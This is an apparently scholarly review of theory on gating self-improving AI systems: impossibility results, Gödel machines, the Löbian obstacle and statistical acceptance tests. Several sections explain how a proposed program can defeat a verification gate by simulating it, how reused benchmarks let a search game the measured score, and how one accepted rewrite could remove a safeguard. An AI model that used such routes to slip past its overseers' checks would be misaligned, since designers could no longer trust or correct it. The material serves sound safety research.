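A self-improving system needs only one good change per round, so it doesn't have to judge every possible change. Moser and colleagues therefore also consider a searcher, which receives the current program and the code of a proposer that generates an endless list of changes. If the list contains an improvement, the searcher must return one, though not necessarily the best. Otherwise it must answer "none".

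This task is also impossible. Suppose the first program on the list is q and the rest are copies of p, which again has a true score of 0. Given the input 0, q runs the searcher on this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher returns q, and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher returns q, it is wrong because q is no better than p. If it returns "none" or a copy of p, it is also wrong, because q is then an improvement.

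### Coin flips, hidden gates and memory

The program q defeats the gate by finding out its verdict. Tossing coins can make the verdict differ from one run to the next, but it can't produce a gate that gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. Suppose such a gate existed and tossed, for example, ten coins. A program without coins could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. That program would be a sound and complete gate, and no such gate exists.

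The argument also works if the number of tosses varies, as long as the gate halts on every sequence. Running every sequence may take impractically long, but the theorem sets no limit on a gate's running time. Gates that tolerate a stated error rate are still possible for scores that finite tests can estimate.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write q. But q still exists, so the gate is still not both sound and complete for all programs. A designer may care only about the programs the proposer will submit, however, and hiding the gate can make harmful ones rarer. This protection weakens as the proposer sees which changes the gate accepts. Moser and colleagues note that generating proposals without feedback from the gate would block the construction, but they consider this a strong restriction.

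A gate with memory can give different verdicts on the same proposal at different times. At any given moment, though, its memory is fixed, so it is an ordinary gate that some program defeats. Adding more automatic reviewers doesn't help either, because a single program can simulate all of them and the messages they exchange.

The theorems apply only to procedures that a program can carry out, so they do not cover a gate that uses input from a person. Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole". The person may still judge wrongly. Someone asked to approve or reject the Goldbach program knows no more about the conjecture than anyone else. People are more useful as a source of information about the goal, which the system may have no other way to get.

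### What time limits restore

Moser and colleagues also prove a positive result that requires limits on the time for testing each program, the number of proposals and the time for generating each proposal. The measured score counts only what a program does within the testing limit. The gate tests the current program, then generates and tests the proposals one by one, skipping any that take too long to generate. It returns the first proposal with a higher measured score than the current program.

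Suppose the sorting gate considers 20 proposals, allows one minute to generate each, and tests every program on 100 lists with a limit of one second per list. It needs at most

20 × 60 + 21 × 100 = 3,300 seconds,

or 55 minutes. The gate is sound for the measured score because it returns a program only after measuring an improvement. It is also complete for the proposals it considers, because it tests every one that is generated in time until it finds an improvement. The limits don't have to be constant. The gate may allow more time for longer programs, for example, provided that it can compute each limit in advance.

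The impossibility proof fails here because q has to run the gate before it can do the opposite. The gate spends up to the full testing limit on each of several programs, so q cannot finish running it within that limit. In the sorting example, q would have one second to carry out a 55-minute procedure. Its measured score is therefore zero, and the gate correctly rejects it.

A shortcut wouldn't help q, because no program can both predict the gate's verdict in time and make it wrong. The gate bases its verdict on what q does within the limit, so working correctly in that time counts in q's favour.

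The guarantee does not cover the true score. If q runs past the limit, it eventually finishes simulating the gate, finds that the gate rejected it and gives the right output, so it is a true improvement that the gate missed.

Moser and colleagues extend the positive result to agents that act in an environment, such as a game. They assume a fixed number of steps, finitely many possible actions and observations, a limit on computation per step, and a computable environment whose probabilities and rewards are exact fractions. Exhaustive testing then follows every possible course of events. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10^20 courses to follow, so the guarantee may require too much computation to be practical.

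If rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always tell whether two scores are equal. A gate can still accept a change when its approximations of the scores prove that the change is better by at least a fixed margin. Such a gate is sound, but it misses smaller improvements.

### How accepted updates can lower the true score

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score can still accept a series of changes that make the system worse. Moser and colleagues construct such a series for any even number of tasks. In the six-task case, the true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves, and the measured score is the number it solves within the time limit.

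The first version solves all six tasks, but each just after the time limit. The first update makes the program solve task 1 immediately and fail task 6. The second update does the same with tasks 2 and 5, respectively, and the third with tasks 3 and 4.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
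| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the measured score by one, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. The gate cannot detect the loss because a task the program solves too late counts the same as one it never solves. None of these programs runs the gate or depends on its output, so the decline would still occur if self-reference were prevented.

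The example shows that such a decline is possible, but not how often it happens. It also assumes that late answers are valuable. If users never wait longer than the limit, the third update leaves them with three useful answers instead of none.

Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit in each round, for speed, and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. In the example, a slightly longer limit would give the four versions scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. A designer who had kept the original could then return to it. But a program could also delay its answers past the longer limit, and no finite limit rules this out for all programs. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

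### Whether worst-case theorems matter in practice

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem and Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system is correctly implemented.

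The LessWrong post *design implement and verify* makes the same objection using a program that adds two numbers correctly only if some arbitrary Turing machine never halts, which is not how anyone builds a calculator. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) also disputes the conclusions of Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether we can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

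The objection is convincing against the claim that nobody can build a system and know that it is safe. It is weaker for a self-improving system, because the proposer writes the programs and no engineer chooses each one with an understanding of why it works. A search that keeps whatever the gate accepts will tend to find the gate's mistakes. Most of those mistakes will probably be ordinary loopholes, not programs like q.

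A designer can respond by allowing only changes in a form that the gate can check. The gate then rejects some real improvements, but it can still be sound. Gates that require a proof with every change work this way.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies a similar argument to systems that certify their own general intelligence, which he defines as performance on a stated distribution of tasks with stated resources. He argues that no computable procedure can certify general intelligence both soundly and completely, and concludes that self-improvement schemes that rely on such certificates are ill-posed. This matters little for a loop that only needs to confirm a higher measured score.

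### Building from operations that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose designing systems so that no one has to determine whether an arbitrary system has a desired property. They start from a finite set of models and operations proved to have the property and to preserve it when combined. Developers can build an unlimited number of systems from these parts, all of which have the property.

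Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. If its input has L bits, a program can run the network on all 2^L inputs and decide whether every output passes any given computable test. Checking every input is rarely practical, though. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10^236 possible inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest examining the regions in which the network behaves linearly instead, which may take less work.

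They also describe a less demanding method, which checks outputs while the system runs. A judge program examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a default that it is known to accept. The combined system then never gives an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network contains. This works for any model that always halts, but the judge has to encode the goal. If the goal has no short description, writing the judge is as hard as before, and a learned judge makes errors of its own.

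The guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop. A language model that produces one piece of text within a fixed limit always halts, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not. The judge may also approve every output and still miss harm that results from many of them together. Melo and colleagues restore halting with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any reward. The counter is more reliable, because the penalty works only if the agent maximises that function.

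Halting alone doesn't make every property decidable. For example, a program could take a whole number n ≥ 2 and check whether 2n is the sum of two primes. It would halt on every input, but the claim that it always answers "yes" is Goldbach's conjecture. Exhaustive checking also requires a limit on input size, and Melo and colleagues' neural network has one. They acknowledge that even a decidable question may take too long to settle, and they recommend designs with about 2^80 possibilities to check rather than 2^1,000,000. A machine that checked 10^18 possibilities a second would need two weeks to check 2^80.

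In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that the difficulty remains even for finite systems. A program can check one fixed finite system, though the worst cases may take impractically long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita takes these structures to represent all the hardware and environments a system might ever have. The result matters if a designer wants one certificate for all of them, but not if the designer sets a maximum size in advance.

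Gumbau Mezquita also studies a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule can make a safe program unsafe, then under some further conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next step will change its safety status. He concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

This conclusion is stronger than his theorem supports. In his example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the rule produces a successor that runs forever on every input except 0, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one will not be. More importantly, the theorem does not apply to a rule that never makes a safe program unsafe. A system could replace its neural network in every round but keep the same judge and time limits, and every version would still give only outputs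 that the judge accepts. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up generality, since the system can no longer make arbitrary changes to itself. It cannot change the judge, even to correct a mistake.

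## Rewriting code only after a proof

A self-improving system cannot correct mistakes in the part that decides on changes if that part is fixed. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that can rewrite any of its own software, including that part, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. If the axioms behind the proofs are true, the system never accepts a harmful change. However, it misses improvements that have no proof, and it has difficulty approving successors that reason the same way it does.

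### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The goal is a utility function u, typically the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].

Every proof starts from axioms that the designer writes in a formal language. They describe:

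- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- what the machine gets rewards for, and what its actions and computing time cost
- what the designer knows about the environment, such as a set of probability distributions that contains the true one
- the initial contents of the memory, including the code of both programs
- the utility function
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability

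The code can appear in its own axioms because a program can reconstruct its own text, as in Kleene's recursion theorem.

The searcher runs programs called proof techniques. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory. Every line of a proof is therefore valid, so the proof doesn't need to be checked afterwards. A technique can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software.

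The search succeeds when a proof ends in the target theorem:

u(switch to the replacement at time t) > u(keep the current software at time t).

Keeping the current software includes continuing to search for other replacements. The machine switches to the replacement at time t, which is slightly in the future because the machine needs time to confirm that it has found a target theorem. The replacement may overwrite the learning algorithm, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, but a new utility function has to be better as measured by the old one.

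Suppose the machine earns one unit of reward for each list it sorts. Its sorting routine takes 1,000 steps per list, while a replacement takes 500 but needs a million steps to install. With 10^12 steps left, the machine can sort about a billion lists with the old routine and two billion with the new one. The proof only has to show that the time saved exceeds the million steps. If the replacement deleted the proof searcher, the proof would also have to show that the searcher would not have found something even better, such as a routine that takes 250 steps, soon enough to matter.

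### What the optimality theorems guarantee

In his global optimality theorem, Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine rewrites itself, starting the replacement has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows from the target theorem, because the value of keeping the current software includes every replacement the searcher might find later. The machine therefore never accepts a small improvement that rules out a larger one it would otherwise have reached. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher, so a much better program may exist that this searcher would never find.

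Consistency is also a weaker condition than truth. Consistent axioms may describe a processor that never makes errors when the real one occasionally does. From them, the machine may prove that it can save time by deleting its backup copies. Schmidhuber suggests probabilistic axioms for unreliable hardware, but the probabilities still have to be right. The goal also has to be specified correctly. If it has no short description, the designer has to write a very long utility function or define utility by something outside the machine, such as a reward signal. If the designer uses a reward signal, the theorem covers that signal, whether or not it matches what the designer wanted.

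The other theorem concerns the speed of the initial proof search, which applies Levin's universal search to proof techniques. If some technique w with prior probability P(w) can prove theorems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs at most a constant times

f(k) / P(w)

steps. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't depend on k, so the search time grows no faster than f(k). But as with universal search, this factor can be far too large in practice.

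Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine can overcome this because it can rewrite its own searcher, whereas Levin's and Hutter's procedures are fixed. For example, it might find a short proof that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worthwhile. This ability is an advantage only after the first such rewrite, which the machine has to find with its original searcher, and neither theorem guarantees that it will do so within its lifetime. If it never does, it keeps its initial learning algorithm and has used part of its computing time on an unsuccessful search.

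### Improvements that have no proof

If a proof gate's axioms are true and its rules of inference are valid, every target theorem it proves is true, but the gate is not complete. The impossibility theorem of Moser and colleagues covers gates that always halt with a verdict. It does not cover an open-ended proof search, which may run forever, but a similar limit applies to what such a search can find.

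For any program *a*, we can write a replacement that sorts every list if and only if *a* never halts, as in the argument for Rice's theorem. Suppose the true score depends only on whether a program sorts every list, and the current program doesn't. Then the replacement is an improvement if and only if *a* never halts.

Suppose the axioms let us prove that a program never halts in all but finitely many of the cases where this is true. We could store the exceptions in a table. We could run any other program while searching for a proof that it never halts, and eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so infinitely many true improvements have no proof.

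Adding axioms makes some previously unprovable statements provable, but the same argument applies to the enlarged list, as long as a program can generate it. The machine also can't prove that a new axiom is true unless the axiom already follows from the old ones, in which case the only gain is speed.

Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". This is too strong, since people often accept changes on evidence, without proof. An engineer might reasonably use the Goldbach program to sort lists of a thousand numbers even if nobody proves the conjecture, because computers have checked far larger cases than the program would reach.

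His other reply is that only a limited number of events can occur in a machine's limited lifetime, so theorems about infinitely many inputs hardly matter to it. If the lifetime is fixed and the probabilities are known, calculation could in principle settle every comparison. But a proof that traces the machine's whole future step by step takes longer than that future. To be useful, a proof must be much shorter than the computation it describes, and many true improvements may have no proof that short.

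### What a theory cannot prove about complexity

In the 1970s, Chaitin published a limit on proofs about K(x), the description length of a string x. For every consistent formal theory whose theorems a program can list, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove K(x) > L for any string x. L is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the theory.

Suppose a theory's axioms and rules fit into 10,000 bits. We write a program that searches through all the theory's proofs until it finds one that K(x) > 20,000 for some string x, then prints x. The program needs 10,000 bits for the theory, perhaps 1,000 for the search, and a few more for the number 20,000. If it found such a proof, a program of about 11,000 bits would print x, so the theorem would be false. The program's run would also give a proof within the theory that the theorem is false, so a consistent theory contains no such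 proof.

Almost every record of a million coin tosses has a complexity far above 20,000 bits, but this theory cannot prove this about any of them. A Gödel machine with such axioms may find a shorter way to write a large table, but it cannot prove that a 30,000-bit version is the shortest possible.

The theorem also limits what anyone can prove about the complexity of human values. Finding a short description of those values would refute the thesis that they are complex. But if their shortest description has a million bits, nobody can prove this from axioms that take only 10,000 bits to state.

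Shane Legg proved a similar result about prediction in 2006. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence of bits if all its predictions are correct after some point. A predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more, because a program slightly longer than the predictor can defeat it, as with Solomonoff prediction. Legg also showed that some predictors only slightly more complex than n can learn all these sequences.

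Powerful predictors exist, but for each consistent theory there is a number m such that the theory cannot prove that any predictor belongs to P_n if n is greater than m. Otherwise, a program could search through all the theory's proofs and print the first predictor proved to be in P_n. The program would only need enough bits to describe the theory and n. For a 10,000-bit theory and n = 1,000,000, it might take 11,000 bits, but the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about a million bits, which is too high for the output of such a short program.

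This rules out proofs of very general predictive ability. It matters less for a single rewrite, because the target theorem requires only higher utility under the axioms about the machine's own environment. For example, a proof that a new version makes the same predictions in half the time doesn't need to show that the version belongs to P_n.

### The Löbian obstacle

A self-improving system usually builds successors that will make further changes. Researchers say an agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that share its design. In a 2013 report for MIRI, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to tiling for agents that act only on proofs.

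Suppose Agent 1 reasons in a theory T and performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It considers building Agent 2, which follows the same rule with the same theory, and leaving later decisions to it. Doing nothing is safe. Agent 2 will see things that Agent 1 hasn't seen, so Agent 1 cannot list its actions in advance. It could try to argue as follows:

1. Agent 2 will perform an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
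2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. Therefore everything Agent 2 does is safe.

Agent 1 has to prove each step in T. It can prove the first by inspecting Agent 2's code. The second requires T to prove that its own proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. Agent 1 can therefore prove step 2 only for actions it can already prove safe, so it gains nothing by relying on Agent 2's judgement. If a theory proved step 2 for every statement, including "0 = 1", the theorem implies that it would also prove 0 = 1.

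The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that states "if T proves S, then φ". If T proves S, then T can also prove that it proves S, by checking the proof. Combining this with S gives φ. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ". If T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then it can combine the two statements to get "if T proves S, then φ", which is S. So T proves S, and therefore proves φ.

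The Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when the new code still contains a proof searcher, because the target theorem has to cover the rewrites this searcher will make. Schmidhuber correctly states that any proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later changes, but Löb's theorem makes such a proof hard to obtain. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification. Some rewrites avoid the problem. For example, if a new searcher provably finds the same proofs as the old one in half the time, the machine can compare the two without assuming that the proofs are reliable.

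Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. For a fixed limit of 1,000 bits, T can confirm step 2 for any given statement by checking every possible proof, but there are about 2^1000 of them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, for proofs of bounded length. Let φ(k) be a statement about a limit k. If T can verify for all large k that a sufficiently short proof of φ(k) would make it true, then φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for all large enough k. The paper uses this to show that two copies of a program can cooperate when each cooperates only after finding a short proof that the other will. Löb's theorem helps here because proving that the programs will cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas proving most safety claims doesn't make them true.

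### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ consist of T₀ and the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, but after ten generations the successors are left with T₀ and the chain ends. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless chain in which the theories never fall below a chosen strength. Both constructions rely on specially designed theories, so they don't show that an agent can approve a successor with any ordinary theory it uses.

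The paper's own proposal adds a notion of "assertible" statements to arithmetic. A system can then verify its own soundness in terms of assertibility, and an agent may act when the success of its action is assertible. But the system loses the general principle that every assertible statement is true.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty in standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents. Löb's theorem follows if agents believe the consequences of their beliefs, believe that they hold those beliefs, and believe everything the logic proves. Several standard logics then become inconsistent if they allow self-referential sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. Any such logic must restrict the self-referential sentences or weaken some of the usual assumptions about belief.

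Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a theory can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it also gives probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between a and b. It does not have to give probability 1 to any exact value, and this small uncertainty avoids the contradiction. The result proves that a suitable assignment exists, but no program can compute one.

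Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, gives up exactness but is computable. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices each day so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the prices of the statements "digit number n of π is a 7" stayed at 30% for values of n so large that nobody has time to compute the digits, a trader could profit by selling shares in all of them. The prices must therefore approach 10%, assuming that no efficient program can find a pattern in these digits.

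A logical inductor also develops a form of self-trust. Conditional on its later probability for a statement exceeding 90%, its present probability for that statement is approximately 90% or more. This is a probabilistic substitute for step 2 of Agent 1's argument. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, with no computable bound on when the errors become small, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

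In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use probabilities to study whether an agent would want to modify its own future decisions. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self. They consider updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

In one version of this theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Each plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart without it that produces the same outward behaviour. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, both plans have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation makes every decision and no version of the agent has to trust another. The agent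 might also still modify itself when the two plans are tied.

In another version, the agent chooses each response separately, which can lead to poor coordination. In one example, an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It may then choose red both times, so it would gain from modifying itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent has no incentive to modify itself if they assume such cases don't occur, but they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They replace it with narrower assumptions, including that the agent expects its own calculation of the best joint choice to be reliable. They describe all their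 results as mathematical sketches.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends this work to agents that use a form of logical induction and therefore make errors in their calculations. Under further assumptions about how the agent's decisions depend on one another, the average apparent benefit of self-modification tends to zero over time. The average would still tend to zero if the agent saw a large benefit at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, but a single rewrite at one of those steps could permanently remove a safeguard.

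All these results concern whether an agent keeps its design, so they would also preserve a badly chosen goal. Demski has since turned to a question closer to the designer's problem, which is when one logical inductor should trust another. In the model described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents the progress of AI.

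A designer can also avoid the obstacle by limiting what the system may change. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, prefers to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, with everything below it free to become very powerful. The designer then has to verify only that level, but the system cannot improve it.

### Improvement through experience

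*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that improves itself without searching for proofs of its improvements. The system starts with a small amount of code, called a seed, and builds models of its environment and itself from experience. It adds components as it learns and deletes those that perform badly. It pursues many lines of reasoning in parallel, prioritizes the most valuable, and can postpone less important goals when time or memory runs short.

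The design assumes that a system never has enough knowledge or computing power to find the best action. Nivel and colleagues therefore promise only a best effort and limit the approach to tasks that don't require strictly deterministic behaviour. They report that a prototype learned, by observing real-time conversations, to hold them with people using speech and other signals.

This system could keep the faster sorting routine because it had worked well so far, without a proof that the routine sorts every list. The system can therefore adopt improvements that a Gödel machine would miss, but it can also keep a routine that fails on a list it has not yet sorted. Nivel and colleagues do not let the system rewrite the part that manages its motivations, to stop it from escaping its designers' constraints. The designers still have to specify the top-level goals, because experience mainly teaches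 the system how to achieve them.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical systems built around language models also use statistical estimates and external benchmarks instead of proofs. They find no evidence that current language models have the complete access to their own structure that the paper's formal model of self-improvement requires. Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber co-authored, presents its method as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine but also relies on benchmarks.

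## Accepting changes on statistical evidence

A gate that relies on benchmarks can accept improvements that nobody can prove, but it can also accept changes that scored better only by chance. Statistical tests limit how often this happens. The protection they give depends on which error they limit and on how often the gate reuses its test data.

### Why a higher score is not enough

The simplest gate, often called greedy, accepts every change that raises the measured score. Chen and colleagues work out what happens if no change makes any difference. All versions then have the same true score, and each measured score differs from it by an independent random error. When the gate has tested ten versions, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the tenth sets a new record with probability 1/10. After the original version and N proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is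 therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is 4.2 for 99 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000.

The measured score rises too. Suppose each version attempts its own random sample of 200 tasks and solves half of them on average, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the measured gain would be nearly nine points without any real improvement. In practice, the versions often all attempt the same tasks, which makes their errors similar and can reduce the effect. If the errors were identical, the gate would accept no changes.

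*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a case from APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. In round 17 of a run, the proposer changed one instruction so that, before finishing, the model would consider whether its program passed the first example. On 40 problems, the new version did better on four, worse on two and equally well on 34. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so a greedy gate accepted the change, but the score on separate test problems fell. If coin tosses had decided the six differences, at least four would have favoured the new version about a third of the time.

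Reusing the same tasks makes matters worse, because the search adapts to them. Suppose a benchmark has 200 yes/no questions and returns only the total score. A proposer that has no information about the subject submits 101 random answer sheets. It reverses every answer on the sheets that score below half, then takes a majority vote on each question. The resulting answers are right on about 71% of the benchmark questions, but the proposer's accuracy on new questions is still no better than chance.

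Such worst cases may be uncommon. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found less overfitting than the theoretical worst case on ImageNet, an image benchmark, and Kaggle, a website for prediction contests. However, many self-improving systems also read logs of individual failures, which contain far more information about the test tasks than a total score does.

### Error budgets

A stricter gate accepts a change only if its test result would be unlikely without a real improvement. But even a small error rate adds up over a long run. If the tests are independent, a gate that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proposals has a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance after 100 bad proposals. Lowering the rate to 0.1% delays that point to 1,000 bad proposals, and the chance still exceeds 99% after 5,000.

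A designer can prevent this with an error budget that shrinks over the rounds. For a total budget of δ, test number t gets an error rate of

α_t = δ / (t(t + 1)).

These rates never add up to more than δ, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed their sum, even if the tests depend on one another. With δ = 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of false acceptance, and the 1,000th a chance of about one in 20 million.

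The later tests need more evidence, but the requirement grows slowly. Suppose the gate runs both versions on n new tasks and scores each result from 0 to 1. By a standard bound due to Wassily Hoeffding, an error rate of α requires an average advantage above

√(2 ln(1/α) / n).

A change that gains ten percentage points needs about 740 tasks to pass the first test and about 3,400 to pass the 1,000th. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed.

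### E-values

Fixing the number of tasks in advance is wasteful, because a very good or very bad change may be obvious after a few. E-values let a gate stop early. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from test results, that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It is easiest to understand as the money left after a series of bets against that hypothesis.

Let the hypothesis be that the new version is no better than the old one, and suppose each version either passes or fails each task. We start with one dollar and ignore tasks on which both versions get the same result. On each remaining task, we bet half our money at even odds that the new version wins, so our money grows by 50% if it wins and shrinks by 50% if it loses. If the hypothesis is true, the new version wins at most half of these comparisons in the long run, so the bets make no profit on average.

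Eight wins in a row turn the dollar into $25.63, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis. Four wins and two losses, as in the APPS case, turn it into only $1.27. A gate that accepts a change at $20 would have rejected the APPS change, and the money would not have passed $5.07 with the six results in any order.

The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5% if the hypothesis is true. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $20 would have more than one dollar on average, since 5% of $20 is a dollar. But no stopping rule can make a fair or unfavourable series of bets profitable on average for a gambler who cannot go into debt. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so the gate can check after every task and stop at any point.

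An ordinary significance test isn't designed for checking the data repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result. If the false-positive rate is 5% for a single look, checking up to ten times at equal intervals in this way raises it to about 19%.

### What three gates control

Gao and colleagues compare three statistical gates, including their own, that make different promises:

- The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), from 2025, limits the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. It uses a shrinking error budget.
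- PACE, from 2026, limits the chance of a false acceptance in each single test. It uses e-values but does not correct for the number of tests.
- TRUST, their own gate, limits the expected share of harmful updates among those it accepts.

Suppose a proposer suggests 900 harmful changes and 100 improvements. With an error rate of 5% per test, PACE may accept up to 45 harmful changes on average. If it accepts 45 harmful changes and 80 improvements, more than a third of the accepted changes are harmful. SGM with a total error budget of 5% has at most a 5% chance of accepting any harmful change, but its strict tests may reject most of the improvements. With a limit of 10%, TRUST might accept 80 improvements and about eight harmful changes.

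Limiting the share of harmful updates is sensible if later updates can repair the damage. If a single update could do something irreversible, such as removing a safeguard, a designer instead needs the kind of guarantee SGM provides, even if that means missing many improvements.

### How TRUST works

TRUST counts an update as harmful only if it lowers the true score by at least a margin ε, which Gao and colleagues set at ten percentage points. In each round, it does the following:

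1. It sets an error rate α_t for the new proposal from its remaining budget.
2. It draws up to 40 tasks at random from a fixed pool of 200 and runs both versions on them, one task at a time.
3. After each task, it updates an e-value against the hypothesis that the proposal is harmful.
4. It accepts the proposal as soon as the e-value reaches 1/α_t. If this doesn't happen within 40 tasks, it keeps the old version.

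Let D be the new version's score minus the old version's score on a task, and let Y = (1 + D)/2, so that Y lies between 0 and 1. The e-value M starts at 1, and each task changes it to

M × (1 + η(Y − u)/u),

where η is the fraction of the money at stake. For tasks the gate has not used before, u is (1 − ε)/2 = 0.45, the average value of Y for a version that is exactly ten points worse. If half the money is at stake, a full win raises M by 61% and a full loss halves it. A tie raises M by 5.6%, because ties are evidence that the new version is not ten points worse. In the experiments, TRUST averaged four e-values that staked between 10% and 75%, which avoids having to choose one stake in advance.

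The total budget q is the largest average share of harmful updates among those accepted that the designer will tolerate. If TRUST has already accepted R updates, a test with error rate α_t uses α_t/(R + 1) of the budget. If q = 30% is split equally over 30 rounds, each round can use one percentage point. The first accepted update then needs an e-value of 100, but after four acceptances an e-value of 20 is enough.

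The limit follows from this accounting. A harmful update passes its test with probability at most α_t. If it passes, it makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of all the updates accepted by the end of the run. Its expected contribution to the harmful share is therefore at most α_t/(R + 1), which is the amount the round spends. Total spending never exceeds q, so the expected harmful share is also at most q.

A language model can use the history of the run to increase the spending on proposals that look promising, but it has to decide before the test begins. Poor decisions may cause TRUST to miss improvements, but they don't weaken the limit on harmful updates.

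The proof assumes a limit on how much better a harmful version can do on reused tasks than on new ones. Such a gap can arise because the proposer learns from earlier failures. TRUST allows for it by raising u by β times the chance that the next task is an old one. With β = 0.01, a version that is ten points worse can appear only eight points worse on old tasks. If it looks better than that on old tasks, the guarantee no longer holds.

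Gao and colleagues give no method for estimating β from data. Their experiments also depend heavily on the assumption. With 40 tasks per round, a run uses about two thirds of the pool within five rounds and 89% within ten, so the later tests consist mainly of tasks the run has already used.

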